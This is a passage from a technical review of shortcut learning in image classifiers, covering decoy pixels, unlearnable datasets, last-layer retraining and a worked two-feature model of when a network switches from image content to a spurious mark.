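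However, early stopping does not always help, even when some labels are wrong. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, using 2,800 correctly labelled images of each. They added 1,400 images of automobiles, each labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. During training, they tracked the error on new images of cats and dogs and how many of the automobile labels the network had memorised.

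In small or shallow networks, and in networks where only the output layer was trained, the test error fell and then rose as the network memorised the randomly labelled automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their best test error only after memorising all of them, so stopping earlier did not visibly help. This also held with other loss functions and optimisers, with data augmentation, and, for one residual network, with up to 80% random labels. When the random labels were on cats and dogs instead of automobiles, the deeper networks again deteriorated less than the shallow ones, though some still ended with a test error visibly above their best.

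Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also derive an exact condition for a simpler learner, a kernel method, which makes predictions from fixed similarities between inputs. In their model, a share ε of the training labels is random and the rest follow a linear rule. The strength μ₁ of the kernel's linear part determines how well it picks up the rule, and the strength μ⋆ of its nonlinear part determines how easily it can fit individual samples. Without any other regularisation, stopping early helps exactly when

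μ₁/μ⋆ > c(ε), where c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2).

The threshold is 0.83 with 20% random labels and 0.44 with 50%, so early stopping helps more kernels when there is more label noise. The number of training samples does not affect the threshold. Below the threshold, the kernel can fit every random label while its predictions on new inputs keep improving. Above it, fitting the last random labels makes those predictions worse, though only by a few tenths of a percentage point in one worked example. How deep networks come to behave like the kernels that need no stopping is still an open question.

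The networks that lost most of their clean accuracy in Dang and colleagues' experiments were deep residual networks, broadly the kind that gained nothing from stopping early in the experiments with random labels. Learning a decoy must therefore differ from memorising wrong labels. One difference is that a decoy pixel is the same for a whole class, so a response learned from some images applies to the rest of the class, whereas a large network can apparently memorise one image's wrong label with little effect on other images.

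Wrong labels also differ from decoys in that they contradict the content of their images, so a network that classifies by content has a high loss on those images until it memorises the labels. A decoy indicates the same class as the content in every training image, so a network that classified all of them correctly by content would make no training errors. Something other than training errors would have to cause it to switch to the decoy.

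### Possible reasons for the switch

One likely source is images that are hard to classify by their content. Under the usual classification loss, each image pushes the network towards the correct label with strength 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network already gives that label. Suppose that after three epochs *p* is 0.95 for the easiest 60% of the images and 0.3 for the other 40%. The easy images then contribute 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 to the average push and the hard ones 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, or about nine tenths of the total. The decoy helps with every hard image in the class, whereas content that helps with one may not help with another. Once the network has learned to use the decoy on the hard images, it will use it on the easy ones too.

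Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, provide evidence for this view. They trained a ResNet-20 on ordinary CIFAR-10 and used each image's error early in training to estimate how hard its content was. They then drew a line through the centre of 100 images from one class and trained a network on the modified dataset. To measure how much the network relied on the line, they drew it on test images of another class and counted how many the network assigned to the first class. The network misclassified almost none of the test images this way when the 100 training images were the easiest, but Mulchandani and Kim report that it misclassified almost all of them when the training images were the hardest.

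These 100 images were only 2% of their class, and the experiment does not show whether hard images still matter most when every image, easy or hard, carries the mark. Wu and colleagues' fine-tuning result also raises a doubt. Their network came to rely on the pixel even though, after clean training, it misclassified only about 240 of the 50,000 marked images. Since 100 hard images can have this effect, 240 may be enough, but something else could also be pushing the network toward the pixel.

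That second source is the loss on images the network already classifies correctly. For two classes, the loss on an image is log(1 + e^(−*m*)), where the margin *m* measures how strongly the output favours the correct label. Raising *m* from 3 to 6 reduces the loss from 0.049 to 0.002, although the prediction stays the same. A decoy can provide this extra margin on every training image at once. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (2023) shows this in a linear task where one feature predicts the label perfectly and a larger one, the shortcut, predicts it only most of the time. Ordinary training still produced a model that depended more on the shortcut, because such training favours large margins. With full coverage, the shortcut would also predict the label perfectly, so training should favour it at least as strongly.

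Neither source fully explains why clean accuracy falls. Both train the network to add a response to the mark, but clean test images have no mark. If the network kept using content in the same way, clean accuracy would level off. Since it drops in Dang and colleagues' experiments, learning the noise must also change how the network processes the content or how strongly the output depends on it.

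## The view that image content stays in the network while its output follows the decoy

On a third view, a network often keeps processing image content while its output depends almost entirely on the decoy. If so, it can learn both and use only one, so asking which it learns first is partly the wrong question. Clean accuracy would be a poor guide to what a checkpoint contains, and early stopping could discard checkpoints worth keeping.

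### Last-layer retraining

The layers before an image classifier's output layer turn the image into a list of numbers called features, 512 of them in a ResNet-18. The output layer then computes each class's score as a weighted sum of these features. Suppose one feature responds to wings and another to the decoy pixel for aeroplanes. If the aeroplane score gives the wing feature a weight of 1 and the pixel feature a weight of 10, the prediction will follow the pixel even though the network also detects wings.

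Last-layer retraining can reveal whether a network still represents image content when its output follows the decoy. The method freezes the rest of the network and trains a new output layer on clean data, where the decoy no longer helps. Because the features cannot change, the new layer can only use information they already contain. If it classifies held-out clean images accurately, the features contain image content that the old output layer did not use.

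Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, proposed the method as a remedy for spurious correlations. In one test they trained a ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds with every waterbird on water and every landbird on land. Its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 31.9%, and fitting a new output layer on balanced images raised this to 89.9%. However, the network had started from ImageNet weights. Fitting a new output layer to the ImageNet features, without first training the network on Waterbirds, already gave 88.7%, so most of the content evidently came from pretraining. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) found that pretraining also helps with unlearnable datasets, where the noise dominates the features of networks trained from scratch but not those of pretrained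 networks whose early layers stay frozen.

A network's output can depend on very little of the information inside it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, built networks in which every step is reversible, so the last layer contains the whole image. They used some of that layer's numbers as class scores and left the rest unused. When they combined the scores of one image with the unused numbers of another and ran the network backwards, the result looked like the second image but had exactly the scores of the first.

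These networks preserve the whole image by design, so finding image information in them does not show that they have learned anything. Ordinary networks with random weights also preserve a good deal. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) could decode an object's colour perfectly, and its shape well above chance, from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet. Features learned for other classes can also help a new output layer recognise a class. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that such a layer did so with substantial accuracy even though the network had never trained on that class. Results from last-layer retraining therefore mean little without a baseline.

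### Results on unlearnable datasets

Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, applied the method to eleven unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10. They trained a ResNet-18 on each for 60 epochs and saved a checkpoint after every epoch. For each checkpoint, they fitted a new output layer on 5,000 clean images, a tenth of the original training set, and measured accuracy on clean test images. As a baseline, they did the same with a ResNet-18 with random weights, which reached 35.97%. The table shows the best checkpoint for seven of the datasets, with three other architectures for comparison.

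| Alteration of the training images | ResNet-18 (%) | VGG-16 (%) | GoogLeNet (%) | Vision transformer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (random weights) | 35.97 | 35.69 | 48.08 | 37.40 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 69.99 | 64.73 | 71.70 | 68.97 |
| Class-wise random noise | 66.79 | 72.08 | 62.19 | 55.58 |
| Autoregressive noise | 58.73 | 36.98 | 40.12 | 60.53 |
| Neural tangent noise | 57.12 | 56.03 | 61.24 | 60.53 |
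| One-Pixel Shortcut | 47.70 | 39.63 | 52.02 | 56.04 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 39.56 | 37.84 | 41.08 | 49.57 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 34.09 | 30.47 | 36.32 | 44.90 |

The best evidence for the view that image content stays in the network comes from adversarial poisoning, which adds noise that maximises error, whereas Huang and colleagues' noise minimises it. A ResNet-18 trained on images poisoned this way got 7.96% of clean test images right, which is worse than guessing, but its final checkpoint reached nearly 70% with a new output layer.

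Class-wise error-minimising noise gives the opposite result. The best of the ResNet-18's 60 checkpoints reached 34.09%, so all of them, including the one saved after the first epoch, had less useful features than a random network. Only the vision transformer did better than its random counterpart.

The datasets also differ in when the features are best. With adversarial poisoning and neural tangent noise, the ResNet-18's features improved throughout training, although its clean accuracy was low. With class-wise random noise and autoregressive noise, the features were good only in the first epochs and then got worse. Clean accuracy also peaked early in these two cases before dropping to chance.

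Sandoval-Segura and colleagues attribute this difference to what the noise contains. Error-maximising noise is made of patterns that networks use to recognise classes, so a network that learns the noise also learns useful features. Random and autoregressive noise are synthetic and contain no such patterns. Further training on them gradually corrupts the features that the network learned early on, so clean accuracy falls partly because the features get worse, and not only because the output weights are badly chosen. A decoy pixel is also synthetic, so when a network trains on one, its features seem more likely to improve early and then decay than to improve steadily.

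Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, also found signs that content is lost. They trained 70 ResNet-18s on each of six unlearnable versions of CIFAR-10, and another 70 on clean images, and measured which neurons tended to be active together. Networks whose pattern differed more from that of a clean network tended to have lower accuracy when given a new output layer. They also displayed the intermediate layers' response to a sample image and saw no trace of the image in the networks trained on altered data. This is weak evidence, because a layer can carry information that is not visible. None of their six datasets used a decoy pixel.

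### Separate subnetworks

Qiu and colleagues offer an account of how one network can contain both kinds of feature. In one experiment, each input is a list of +1s and −1s. The core feature is the product of ten of these numbers and always equals the label. The spurious feature is the product of four others. It is much easier to learn and equals the label in a share α of the samples.

In a network with 100 hidden neurons trained at α = 0.9, the neurons split into two groups. Some developed large weights on the four spurious numbers early and kept them, while others later developed large weights on the ten core numbers. Image networks showed a similar split. On pictures made by stacking a spurious image on a core one, 86 neurons mattered for reading out the core feature and 81 for the spurious feature, but only 5 mattered for both.

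This split explains why last-layer retraining can work well. If different neurons carry the two features, a new output layer can reduce the weights on one group without changing those on the other. In the experiment with products, retraining on clean samples raised the ratio of core to spurious weights from 1.58 to 57. Retraining helped most in the early stages of training.

The spurious neurons remained even after the network had learned the core feature. To see why, suppose the core part of the network adds γ_c to the margin for the correct label on every sample. The spurious part adds γ_s when the spurious feature is right and subtracts γ_s when it is wrong. With φ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), the average loss is proportional to

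−α log φ(γ_c + γ_s) − (1 − α) log φ(γ_c − γ_s).

At α = 0.9, the best value of γ_s is log 9, or about 2.2, when the core part contributes nothing. As γ_c grows, the best γ_s falls towards half that value, about 1.1. Qiu and colleagues write that it tends to zero, but minimising their formula gives this higher limit. Even a network that has learned the core feature thoroughly can therefore reduce its loss by giving the spurious feature some weight.

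### What remains at full coverage

Qiu and colleagues limit the claim that networks learn core features despite a spurious one to cases where the correlation is imperfect. This may be because, in their theory, once the spurious part of the network has reached its best possible output, the force that trains the core part is only 4α(1 − α) times what it would be without the correlation. That is 36% at α = 0.9, 4% at α = 0.99 and zero when the correlation is perfect (α = 1). In their experiments, the network still eventually learned the core feature perfectly at α = 0.99.

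At full coverage, though, the force on the core part would reach zero only if the spurious part's output became infinitely confident, which no network achieves in a finite time. If the spurious part alone gives a margin of 3, for instance, the force is 0.047, about a tenth of its initial value of 0.5. The network therefore learns about the content mostly before the decoy has reduced the loss. In the XOR theorem it learns almost nothing in that time, so a new output layer would have little to recover.

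Kirichenko and colleagues tested full coverage without pretraining. The top half of each image showed a handwritten 0 or 1, the spurious feature, and the bottom half showed a harder picture, the core feature, which determined the label. After training on images whose halves always matched, a ResNet-20 scored 0% on the worst combination of halves. They then fitted a new output layer on images with all combinations, and did the same for a comparison network trained only on the top halves.

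This comparison network reached 92.5% when the bottom half was a 7 or a 9, 92.1% when it was a coat or a dress, and 61.4% when it was a car or a truck from CIFAR-10. The network trained on whole images did clearly better only in the first case, with 99%, and scored about the same as the comparison network in the other two. Therefore, only the experiment with 7s and 9s shows that a network learned the core feature at full coverage, and that feature was a simple digit.

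The same work also tested coloured digits in five classes. At full coverage, a new output layer raised the worst accuracy from 0% to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. This looks more encouraging, but it is unclear how much of the 77.3% a random network would have achieved.

Hermann and Lampinen found that training at full coverage can even remove content. They trained an AlexNet on images in which an object's shape and colour each determined the label. Afterwards, colour was almost perfectly readable from the features, but shape was less readable than in an untrained network. When shape and texture each determined the label, texture was likewise less readable than in an untrained network. The effect may be exaggerated, because they kept the checkpoint that was most accurate on validation images with the same correlation as the training images.

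Existing theory offers little support for this view when the spurious feature is a decoy pixel. *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that, in a two-layer linear network, last-layer retraining is guaranteed to work well after ordinary training only if the core feature is less noisy than the spurious one. A pixel of fixed colour and position has no noise, so the guarantee does not apply.

### How much content survives a single pixel

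The most relevant result for decoy pixels is the 47.70% accuracy for the One-Pixel Shortcut. This is only 11.73 points above random features, about a fifth of the gap between random features and a ResNet-18 trained on clean images (94.37%), so the network may have retained little image content.

Even this margin may be too large. The caption to the main plots by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gives 40% for the random network, which would cut the margin to less than 8 points. The 47.70% is also the best of 60 test scores, whereas the baseline is a single network. VGG-16 and GoogLeNet each gained only 3.94 points over random weights. Another caption describes the features from the datasets not in the main plots as no better than random, which is compatible with 47.70% only if the features were briefly better during training.

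Random weights may also be too easy a baseline to beat. The equivalent of Kirichenko and colleagues' comparison would be a network trained on images whose content is unrelated to the label, so that only the pixel predicts it. If a new output layer on that network also reached about 47%, the gain over random weights would come from learning to detect pixels rather than from learning image content.

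The ResNet-18's score may understate how much image content survives. The vision transformer scored 18.64 points higher than its random counterpart, so the result depends heavily on the architecture. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) likewise found in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that architecture and pretraining greatly affect feature quality.

Last-layer retraining may also miss content in earlier layers. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard important attributes before the last layer, and they got better results by fitting the new classifier on features from all layers. The same test on a network trained with decoy pixels might find more content, but it would need a new baseline, because a random network's earlier layers also preserve more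 of the image than its last layers.

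## What decides which feature is learned first, and when reliance comes late

Some networks seem to rely on a decoy from the first epochs, while others first learn image content that the decoy later displaces. A model with only two features can be solved exactly and can produce either order. The order depends on how strong the two features are and how often the image content points to the wrong label. The model is an illustration and leaves out most of what happens in a real network.

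### A model with two features

Each sample has a label *y*, which is +1 or −1, and two input numbers, the decoy and the core feature. The decoy equals *a·y* in every sample, so it always predicts the label. The core feature equals *b·y* in most samples and −*b·y* in the remaining fraction *q*, like a handwritten 7 that looks more like a 1. Here *a* and *b* are the sizes of the two features. Let *m* = 1 − 2*q*, which is 1 if the core feature is always right and 0 if it is wrong half the time.

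A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Let *s* be the decoy's weight times *a*, and *c* the core feature's weight times *b*. These are the two features' contributions to the output. The output times the label is then *s* + *c* where the core feature is right and *s* − *c* where it is wrong. With squared loss, training tries to bring this value to 1 on every sample. Starting from zero weights and taking very small steps, gradient descent follows two equations:

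d*s*/d*t* = *a*²(1 − *s* − *mc*)

d*c*/d*t* = *b*²(*m* − *c* − *ms*)

Time *t* is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The sizes are squared because a larger feature changes its weight faster and also gives each unit of that weight more effect on the output.

### Early lead and final outcome

At the start, *s* and *c* are both zero, so the decoy's contribution grows at rate *a*² and the core feature's at rate *b*²*m*. The core feature therefore leads only if *b*²*m* > *a*². This mirrors Fazla and Hashemi's condition, where the spurious feature is the one that is sometimes wrong.

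Training ends when both rates are zero. The second equation then gives *c* = *m*(1 − *s*), and substituting this into the first gives (1 − *s*)(1 − *m*²) = 0. If *q* is strictly between 0 and one half, *m*² is less than 1, so the only solution is *s* = 1 and *c* = 0. The model ends up relying entirely on the decoy, however faint it is, because only the decoy fits every sample.

A faint decoy does take longer to win. If *a* is much smaller than *b*, the core feature's contribution rises to about *m* while *s* is still close to zero. From then on *c* stays close to *m*(1 − *s*), and the first equation becomes d*s*/d*t* = *a*²(1 − *m*²)(1 − *s*). Both 1 − *s* and *c* therefore shrink at a rate of about *a*²(1 − *m*²), and the decoy overtakes the core feature at about

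*t* = ln(1 + *m*) / [*a*²(1 − *m*²)].

If the core feature is never wrong (*q* = 0), the decoy cannot take over late in training. The brackets in the two equations are then identical, so *s* and *c* stay in the ratio *a*² to *b*² throughout, and whichever feature leads at the start stays ahead.

When *b* = 1, *a* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.1, *m* is 0.8 and the core feature's contribution reaches 0.75 by *t* = 3. It peaks at 0.78 at about *t* = 5.6, when the decoy's contribution is only 0.03. The decoy overtakes the core feature at about *t* = 163. If *a* is 0.3 instead, the decoy overtakes at about *t* = 18, so a window of only a few epochs would suggest that the decoy is not much weaker than the core features.

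With *a* = 1, the difference *s* − *c* equals 1 − e^(−0.2*t*). This is positive at every *t* above zero, so the decoy leads from the start and there is no window.

The takeover also comes later when the core feature is more reliable. With *a* = 0.1, it comes at about *t* = 1,700 if 1% of the samples have the wrong sign and at about *t* = 17,000 if 0.1% do. An ordinary training run could end long before that, so the sharp difference between *q* = 0 and a very small *q* matters less in practice.

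Weight decay, which continually shrinks every weight, can prevent the takeover. It disadvantages faint features because a small input needs a large weight to have much effect. In the example, with a decay strength of *a*², or 0.01, the decoy ends up contributing about 0.27 and the core feature about 0.58. Malhotra and colleagues found that weight decay did not stop networks from relying on a single pixel, which suggests that their pixel was not faint in this sense.

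### How the takeover looks on validation data

The test data determine whether the takeover is visible. If the decoy is absent, only the core feature contributes, and the mean squared error is (*c* − *m*)² + 1 − *m*². The error is lowest when *c* is close to *m*, near the early peak. But accuracy depends only on the sign of the output, so it stays at 90% as long as *c* is positive.

If the decoy is random, accuracy is 90% while *c* is larger than *s* and falls to 50% as soon as *s* exceeds *c*. If the decoy matches the label, as it does on contaminated validation data, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% at that point. The table shows the example with *a* = 0.1.

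| Time *t* | Decoy *s* | Core *c* | Squared error, no decoy | Accuracy, no decoy (%) | Accuracy, random decoy (%) | Accuracy, matching decoy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 5.6 | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.36 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| 500 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.80 | 90 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 90 | 50 | 100 |

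The three-epoch window looks partly like this. But Dang and colleagues tested on images without noise, and in the two-feature model, accuracy on such images does not fall.

The fading of the core feature may explain the difference. In a real network, other parts of the image also affect the output, and a weak contribution from the core features may no longer outweigh them. If these other influences add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the model's output, accuracy without the decoy is still 90% at the peak, but it falls to about 70% by *t* = 500 and 54% by *t* = 1,000. A network could therefore lose clean accuracy because its output depends less and less on content, even if its earlier layers process the content as before.

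### Fast and slow modes

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, analyse a similar rise and decay, but they start from a two-layer linear model that has already converged. They remove the direction in which it encodes an unwanted feature and continue training. The model soon begins to encode the feature again in other directions. Meanwhile, it puts extra weight on core features that correlate with the unwanted one, which recovers some of the lost performance.

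To get an exact solution, they assume squared loss and let the core and unwanted features learn equally fast, at rate μ. If ρ is the correlation between the unwanted feature and the relevant core direction, the model's reliance on the unwanted feature, as a share of its original reliance, is

1 − ½(e^(−μ(1+ρ)*t*) + e^(−μ(1−ρ)*t*)).

The extra weight on the core direction, measured on the same scale, is

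½(e^(−μ(1−ρ)*t*) − e^(−μ(1+ρ)*t*)).

The 1 + ρ term is the fast mode and the 1 − ρ term is the slow one. The core weight rises with the fast mode and decays with the slow one, while reliance on the unwanted feature only grows. With μ = 1 and ρ = *m*, these are the formulas for *c* and *s* in the two-feature model when *a* = *b* = 1.

Fel and colleagues propose stopping training when the extra core weight peaks, at *t* = ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]/(2μρ). At a correlation of 0.95, only 2.1% of the loss caused by the removal remains at that point, while reliance on the unwanted feature has returned to 53% of its original level. With no correlation, reliance would be back at 86% by the time the loss had fallen that far. Stopping early gains almost nothing when the correlation is weak, because the core features then cannot make up for the missing one.

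The different starting point matters for decoy pixels because a new network has to learn the core features from nothing, while the model of Fel and colleagues has already learned them. In their model, the weights of the core features rise above their converged values and then return to them. But Fel and colleagues also point out that equal learning speeds are close to the worst case for early stopping. When the decoy is much fainter than the core feature, a new network can learn most of the core feature before the decoy contributes more than a few percent.

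### Logistic loss and margins

Classifiers normally train with logistic loss or its multiclass version, not squared loss. This loss keeps falling as the margin (the output times the label) grows, so the weights never converge.

In the two-feature example with *a* = 0.1, logistic loss first brings *c* to about ln[(1 − *q*)/*q*], or 2.2. As the decoy's contribution grows, *c* falls towards half that value, 1.1. The decoy overtakes the core feature at about *t* = 1,000, several times later than with squared loss. Its contribution then grows roughly like the logarithm of *t*, reaching about 8.7 at *t* = 1,000,000. Although the decoy eventually dominates, *c* stays positive, so accuracy without the decoy stays at 90% indefinitely.

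Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, study essentially the same model with the roles reversed. The core feature is always right, and the spurious feature is right with probability *p*. After unlimited training, the model relies only on the core feature. But they prove for the closely related exponential loss that the spurious feature's contribution relative to the core feature's falls only in proportion to 1/ln *t*. The decline is slower when *p* is higher.

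In their setting, the slow decline is harmful because it preserves a spurious feature that the network learned early in training. When every training sample contains a decoy, the spurious feature is the fully reliable one, so the same slow decline preserves some of the core feature.

Such training approaches the max-margin solution, which gives every training sample at least a fixed margin with the smallest possible weights. The hardest samples determine how large the weights must be, so they have much more influence at the end of training than at the start.

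Nagarajan and colleagues passed MNIST images through a fixed layer of random weights and found that the weights needed to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9 by content grew with the number of training images. They suspect this is because larger samples contain rarer and harder images. A spurious feature can provide the margin with smaller weights, and they prove that a max-margin classifier relies on it more when content alone needs much larger weights for the whole dataset than for the counterexamples. As counterexamples disappear, flipping the sign of the spurious feature becomes enough to cause an error.

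The trade-off is easy to calculate when the decoy is in every sample. Let γ be the smallest margin that the best content-only classifier achieves on any training image when its weights have length 1. If the decoy supplies a share σ of the required margin, its weight must be σ/*a*, and the content weights must have length (1 − σ)/γ. The sum of their squares is smallest when

σ = *a*²/(*a*² + γ²).

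This is the same ratio as in the two-feature model with *q* = 0, except that γ, the strength of the core features on the hardest image, replaces *b*. A network can therefore come to rely on the decoy late in training even if image content never points to the wrong label. Suppose the core features have strength 1 on typical images but only 0.05 on the hardest one, and the decoy has size 0.1. Early in training, the decoy contributes about 1% of the output on a typical image, but in the max-margin solution it supplies 80% of the margin on the hardest image.

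The content of an easy image could still provide enough margin to override a wrong decoy. The number of images the network would misclassify depends on how many have margins close to the smallest one, which could be most of them in a large network that fits every training image closely.

Losses that keep all margins equal would not prevent reliance on the decoy. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* proposes such losses and analyses a linear task in which only the core feature is perfectly reliable. It proves that, with more samples than input dimensions, a classifier with equal margins on all samples depends on that feature alone. When the decoy is present in every training sample and the core feature is sometimes wrong, only the decoy can give every sample the same margin. Squared loss also favours equal margins, so it removes all reliance on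 the core feature in the two-feature model, while logistic loss leaves some.

### What changes in nonlinear networks

In the linear model with *q* above zero and squared loss, feature sizes affect only how long the takeover takes. In nonlinear networks, they can also affect which feature dominates at the end. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it). They built inputs from a core feature with a predictivity of 90% and a shortcut whose predictivity and size they varied. They measured how much more each model relied on the shortcut than the statistically best classifier would.

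Linear models showed little excess reliance on the shortcut. Networks with a single nonlinear hidden layer did show it, and deeper networks showed more. When the shortcut was 64 times larger than the core feature, networks relied on it too much even though its predictivity was only 85%. Hermann and colleagues also proved, for very wide two-layer networks and under some approximations, that feature size biases networks with ReLU activations but not linear ones.

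They tested size in images by drawing a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label. A ResNet-18 relied more on the larger object, even when its colour predicted the label less reliably. Availability must depend on more than area, though, because networks do rely on decoy pixels, which by area alone should be among the least available features in an image. A decoy pixel also has a fixed position and often an extreme colour, and Wu and colleagues found that fixing its position mattered most.

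*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK) to describe how quickly a network learns each of many features. The NTK measures how training on one input affects the output for another. It divides what a very wide network can learn into components, each with a number λ called its eigenvalue. With learning rate η and squared loss, the remaining error in a component shrinks as e^(−ηλ*t*), so components with large eigenvalues are learned first.

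Lim and colleagues prove that, in linear networks, features shared by large groups of samples have larger eigenvalues. They also examined a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with a 3-by-3 patch in the corner of most images of one class, and found that the components with the largest eigenvalues were concentrated on the patch. A mark shared by every image of a class should have a larger eigenvalue for the same reason, although a very small or faint mark could still have a small one.

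Margins do not fully explain Lim and colleagues' results, because linear networks could still favour features from the larger groups of samples even with a penalty on large margins. Lim and colleagues attribute this to variation among the samples within each group. When that variation was very small, the relative sizes of the groups no longer affected the final decision boundary in their two-dimensional experiment with a ReLU network.

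The optimiser also affects which features a network relies on. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares SGD with Adam, which rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradient. In a task with simple spurious features and complex core features that always matched the label, networks trained with SGD relied heavily on the spurious features, while those trained with Adam made more use of the core ones and had higher test accuracy.

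Adam may not help against a decoy pixel, because its rescaling speeds up the learning of features with small gradients, and in the two-feature model the slow feature may be the decoy. If both weights moved at the same speed, the decoy's contribution would initially grow in proportion to *a* instead of *a*². For a faint decoy, this could considerably shorten the window before the network relies on it.

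For the decoy to take over late, the network must also be able to learn it. The linear model always learns it, given enough time, but *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) shows that nonlinear networks can fail to learn a perfectly reliable feature. The features in these experiments are parities, meaning whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input bits is odd or even. Longer inputs make the feature harder to learn.

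In one experiment, five easy but weak features each matched the label in 60% of samples, and a sixth, harder feature always matched it. Paren trained a multilayer perceptron (a plain fully connected network) and a small transformer on 8,000 samples for 100,000 steps. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, but they struggled to use the reliable feature once its string had 10 or more bits. With the easiest weak features, they began to fail at 14 bits. When every batch contained new samples, the perceptron improved, but the transformer often did worse.

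A network might therefore never rely mainly on a decoy during a realistic training run if it can recognise the decoy only by combining many pixels. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single pixel of fixed colour and position, because even a linear model can detect it.

### Measures of ease in real networks

The sizes *a* and *b* have no direct equivalent in a photograph, so researchers estimate how easy a feature is to learn from the behaviour of trained networks. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (Murali, Puli and colleagues, 2023) uses prediction depth, roughly the number of layers a network needs to classify an image. After each layer, a simple classifier predicts the image's label from the training images whose representations at that layer are most similar to its own. The prediction depth is the earliest layer after which this prediction no longer changes.

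Murali and colleagues then tested whether a spurious feature is harmful only if it is easier than the core feature. They used stacked images like those of Kirichenko and colleagues, with the core feature in the bottom half and a perfectly correlated spurious feature in the top half. After training a ResNet-18, they blanked out the top half and measured accuracy on the core feature alone. With two classes, guessing gives 50%. The table shows the mean depth of each dataset in brackets. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and Kuzushiji-MNIST contains handwritten Japanese characters.

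| Core feature (depth) | Spurious feature (depth) | Accuracy on core feature alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 98.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | MNIST (2.2) | 50.75 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 98.30 |
| Kuzushiji-MNIST (5.0) | MNIST (2.2) | 50.48 |
| MNIST (2.2) | CIFAR-10 (6.8) | 99.50 |
| MNIST (2.2) | Kuzushiji-MNIST with a white patch (1.1) | 68.78 |

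The network almost completely ignored the harder spurious features, although they matched the label in every training image. This fits the two-feature model with *q* close to zero, where the feature that leads at the start still leads at the end. Because the core features predicted the label almost perfectly, the experiment does not test whether a harder spurious feature would take over later in training when the core features are less reliable.

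The patch in the last row is the closest to a decoy pixel. It measured 5 by 5 pixels and marked only one of the two classes. Its depth of 1.1 means the network could recognise it almost at once, yet accuracy on the core feature averaged 68.78% over four runs, with a standard deviation of about 20 points. Reliance on even a very easy mark therefore varied between runs, at least when the core feature was a simple digit.

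Prediction depth can also give a warning without clean images. In Murali and colleagues' experiments, a suspicious peak of images with low prediction depth appeared within two epochs, while accuracy on data like the training data looked normal. The peak shows only that an easy feature is available, so someone still has to check whether that feature is spurious.

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) instead trained networks on data in which several features were equally reliable. In one dataset, the colour, size, shape and orientation of a simple object each determined the label in every training image. They then tested the networks on all combinations of these features and counted how often the predictions followed each feature.

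A fully connected network and a vision transformer followed colour almost 100% of the time. A ResNet-20 also preferred colour but made some use of the other features. When the researchers left colour out, size became the preferred feature. The order of preference was largely the same across ten random initialisations, so it depends much more on the features than on the starting weights.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the order by the length of each feature's shortest description, since simpler features correspond to more of the possible weight settings. They also found that the loss was flatter around solutions that used the preferred features, as Wu and colleagues did around the single-pixel solution. Both findings help explain which solution training ends at, but they don't explain when the network reaches it.

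Language models show a similar order of preference. In one set of experiments, Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, learned to separate texts that differed in two features, such as Spanish computer code and English prose. Tests on Spanish prose and English code then showed which feature the classifier followed. The experiments covered 37 features in 663 pairs, and each feature received a single strength score, similar to a chess rating. When the whole model was trained, the difference in strength correctly predicted the dominant feature 92.4% of the time for pairs left out of the calculation.

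However, a feature's strength did not depend on the text alone. A linear classifier trained on the model's internal activations also ranked features consistently, but its ranking agreed only weakly with the fully trained model's. For some pairs of features, the dominant one changed when the pairing was reversed. The model learned to classify by mood when the two classes were confident, happy texts and hedged, sad texts, but by confidence when they were confident, sad texts and hedged, happy texts.

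## Whether it matters that every sample carries the decoy

Leaving a fifth of the training images unmarked restores most of a network's accuracy on clean images. Dang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10 and varied coverage, the share of images that carried an alteration. The network scored 83.90% on clean test images when 80% of the training images carried error-minimising noise, and 19.93% when all of them did. For the One-Pixel Shortcut, which paints one conspicuous pixel per class, the figures were 92.02% and 21.71%.

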